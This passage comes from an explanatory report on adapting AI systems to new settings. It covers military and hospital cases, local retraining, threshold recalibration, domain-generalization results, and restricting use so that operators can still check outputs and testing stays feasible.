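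Both sides can accept early use where mistakes do little harm. Sweeney, who wants engineers to work inside Air Force units and improve software with its users, says that a new fuel-planning tool should not first be used on a flight across an ocean. Sweeney's evidence is the history of earlier technologies and an imagined engineer's career, which supports trying the approach but does not prove that it works. RUSI's commentary warns that faster operations can leave people too little time to deliberate, and calls for continual testing of both the models and the procedures around them. Another compromise is silent running, in which the system runs on real cases from the first day while people still make the decisions without it.

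### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train on data from the place of use, as Maven's team did in Ukraine. Researchers have also tried to do without local data by using training methods that discourage a network from relying on false cues specific to one site. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested several of these methods on medical data. The methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the false cue was extremely strong, and even then they did much worse than a model trained on data without the cue. Newer methods may do better, but a developer who can collect varied real data has good reason to do that first.

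A system retrained on local data can learn local shortcuts, such as relying on which of Mount Sinai's two types of scanner took an image. The hospital also has to set aside some of its labelled cases to check the result. With 200 labelled cases of a disease, it might use 100 to retrain the system and 100 to test it. If the new version finds 90 of the 100 test cases, its sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%.

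A hospital with fewer cases can change the threshold without retraining the network. This needs much less data because the hospital sets one number instead of millions. It works if the system still ranks patients well and only the scores have shifted. The hospital has to set the threshold using its own cases, as with Epic's second sepsis model.

Some problems are easier to fix outside the software, as with the darkrooms in Punjab and the coaching at Penda, but the simplest remedy is often to restrict what the software may be used for. Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of Air Force battle management programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for limiting what AI does at first, so that operators still have a fair idea of what the results should look like and can check them. Ukrainian drones have a limited task of this kind, following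 a target the pilot has chosen, and the reported gains are large. MASAI's software was also limited, in that it could reduce the number of radiologists reading a mammogram from two to one but never to none.

Restricting the conditions of use also makes thorough testing feasible. If an army permits a detector in only two kinds of terrain, two kinds of weather, and two settings for each of the other three factors, the number of combinations falls from 1,024 to 32. At 30 trials per combination, the test takes 960 trials instead of 30,720. The restriction has to hold in practice, though. An army that tested its detector only in clear weather needs software that switches it off in fog, or a commander willing to do without it.
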